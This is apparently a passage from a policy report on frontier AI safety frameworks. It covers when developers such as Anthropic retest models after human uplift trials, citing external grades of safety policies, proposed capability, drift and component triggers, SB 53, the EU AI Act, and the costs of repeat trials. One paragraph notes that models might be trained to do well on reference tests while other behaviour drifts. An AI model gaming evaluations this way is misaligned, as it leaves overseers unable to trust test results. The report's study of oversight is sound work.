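Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

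These grades cover whole policies, so 34% doesn't measure how often Anthropic tests its models. They also predate the February 2026 rewrite. But two of the general criticisms apply to retesting. Companies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell whether it kept its word. And some policies had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues also argued that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Anthropic had removed its sixfold margin in 2024, though it explained why.

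The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers the rewritten policy. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade of nine companies, but the index concludes that the industry's safety frameworks "have weak teeth". It asks Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments on pausing and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A numerical definition of "significantly more capable" would fit the second request, although the institute doesn't specifically ask for one.

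Anthropic has a reasonable answer to demands for numerical triggers: it has already tried one, and that fourfold trigger gave little guidance on late post-training. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. But when testing is left to Anthropic's discretion, outsiders can't check whether it skipped a test it should have run.

Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers based on what a model does instead of how much compute went into it:

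- **Capability:** A company would fully re-evaluate a model if its scores on a set of benchmarks changed by more than a fixed amount, its refusals changed significantly, or it gained a dangerous ability it had lacked before.
- **Drift:** A company would update its documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts changed beyond a set limit.
- **Component:** A company would disclose changes to the surrounding system, such as its classifiers, instructions or tools, within a fixed time.

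Abraham and Bucknall designed these triggers for changes after release, but the capability trigger would work equally well for changes between an uplift trial and the launch. The component trigger would cover products like Fable 5, where a change to the classifiers could alter which model answers a biology question even if the weights stayed the same. They offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. They also warn that companies might train models to do well on the reference tests while other behavior drifted. To counter this, they suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some of them secret.

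### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which weights to test, so an uplift trial on an older snapshot would probably not violate it.

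As passed in 2025, the law also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. How much this requirement adds depends on what counts as substantial. Abraham and Bucknall criticize AI rules in general for relying on such terms without tying them to clear changes in behavior.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework meeting set criteria for managing risk. The European Commission has published an indicative compute threshold for when a modification is substantial, but Abraham and Bucknall note that it applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the system around the model. A compute threshold would also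 share the weakness of Anthropic's old fourfold trigger.

The code doesn't necessarily call for equal effort on every release. METR's safety framework template, which METR (2025) first based on a draft of the code, has separate headings for the timing of assessments and for "similarly safe or safer models". Anthropic reasons similarly when it clears a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one.

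### Is testing too rushed before a launch?

McCaslin and colleagues write that many teams across the industry do this testing under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of mistakes. Anthropic has acknowledged such pressure when describing how it used Opus 4.6 to debug that model's own tests. Outside evaluators also have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and UK AISI had for less than a week.

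With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat runs. But Charnock and colleagues note that a longer evaluation also takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release schedule. They suggest that basic access with little information may be enough for a minor update, and that larger jumps in capability call for deeper access.

In April 2025, Adler proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models to prevent rushed testing, arguing that safety shouldn't put a company behind its competitors. If every company had to wait, none would lose its place by testing properly. This is a stronger argument than asking Anthropic alone to slow down.

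But a minimum period would not solve the snapshot problem unless the rule also specified when the period began. If it began when testers received their first snapshot, a company could keep training the model while the required weeks passed. If it began when the weights became final, testers would have the right version, but every late correction would restart the period. As a compromise, the rule could let a company make late changes without restarting the period if the new version passed a short set of comparison tests.

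STREAM suggests a more modest remedy, that companies report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Anthropic could also report the date it took each snapshot. Readers could then see how much training time separated the human trials from the release, and whether anyone had time to act on a worrying result.

### How much would it cost to retest everything?

The human trials would be the expensive part, and the Claude 4 trial can be used to estimate how many people a repeat would need. Sonnet 4 would have needed a gain of 21 points to match Opus 4. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, a new trial would need about seven people using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Anthropic's groups of eight to ten were big enough for that.

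Opus 4 was 7 points from the limit. Detecting a gain of 7 points with the same reliability would take about 55 people per version, or 220 person-days for a two-day task, and experts would then have to grade 110 plans. When a model is that close, it makes more sense to apply the stronger protections without waiting for a clear result, as Anthropic did, provided those protections exist.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
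|---|---|---|---|
| Name the version behind each score | A little staff time | Which results come from older snapshots | Any change in ability |
| Run fixed automated tests on both versions | Computing time, and a helpful-only version of the final snapshot | A broad gain in ability | A change in how well the model helps a person |
| Have both versions write laboratory protocols alone | Expert graders | Better planning over a long task | A change in how well the model guides a novice |
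| Repeat the human trial | New participants, grading and a delay | A large change in uplift | A modest change, unless the groups are much larger |

The automated tests would be the best place to start. Anthropic could make a helpful-only version from the final snapshot, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, then run that version and the trial snapshot through the same tests with the same software. It could decide beforehand how large a difference would reopen the question, and publish both scores. That would avoid a mismatched comparison like the one it made with Opus 4.1.

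Such a set would have to include long tasks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these benchmarks the only evaluations that are easy to compare over time and between companies, which makes them convenient for comparing two snapshots. But models saturate these benchmarks, as Opus 4.6 largely did, so Anthropic would have to replace the tasks as models improved and run each new task on the old snapshot too.

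If the final version did clearly better on the long tasks, Anthropic could have experts grade protocols that each version had written without human help, and recruit new participants only if the grades differed too. Most releases would then need no second human trial, and only the few models that had changed the most since the first trial would be delayed.
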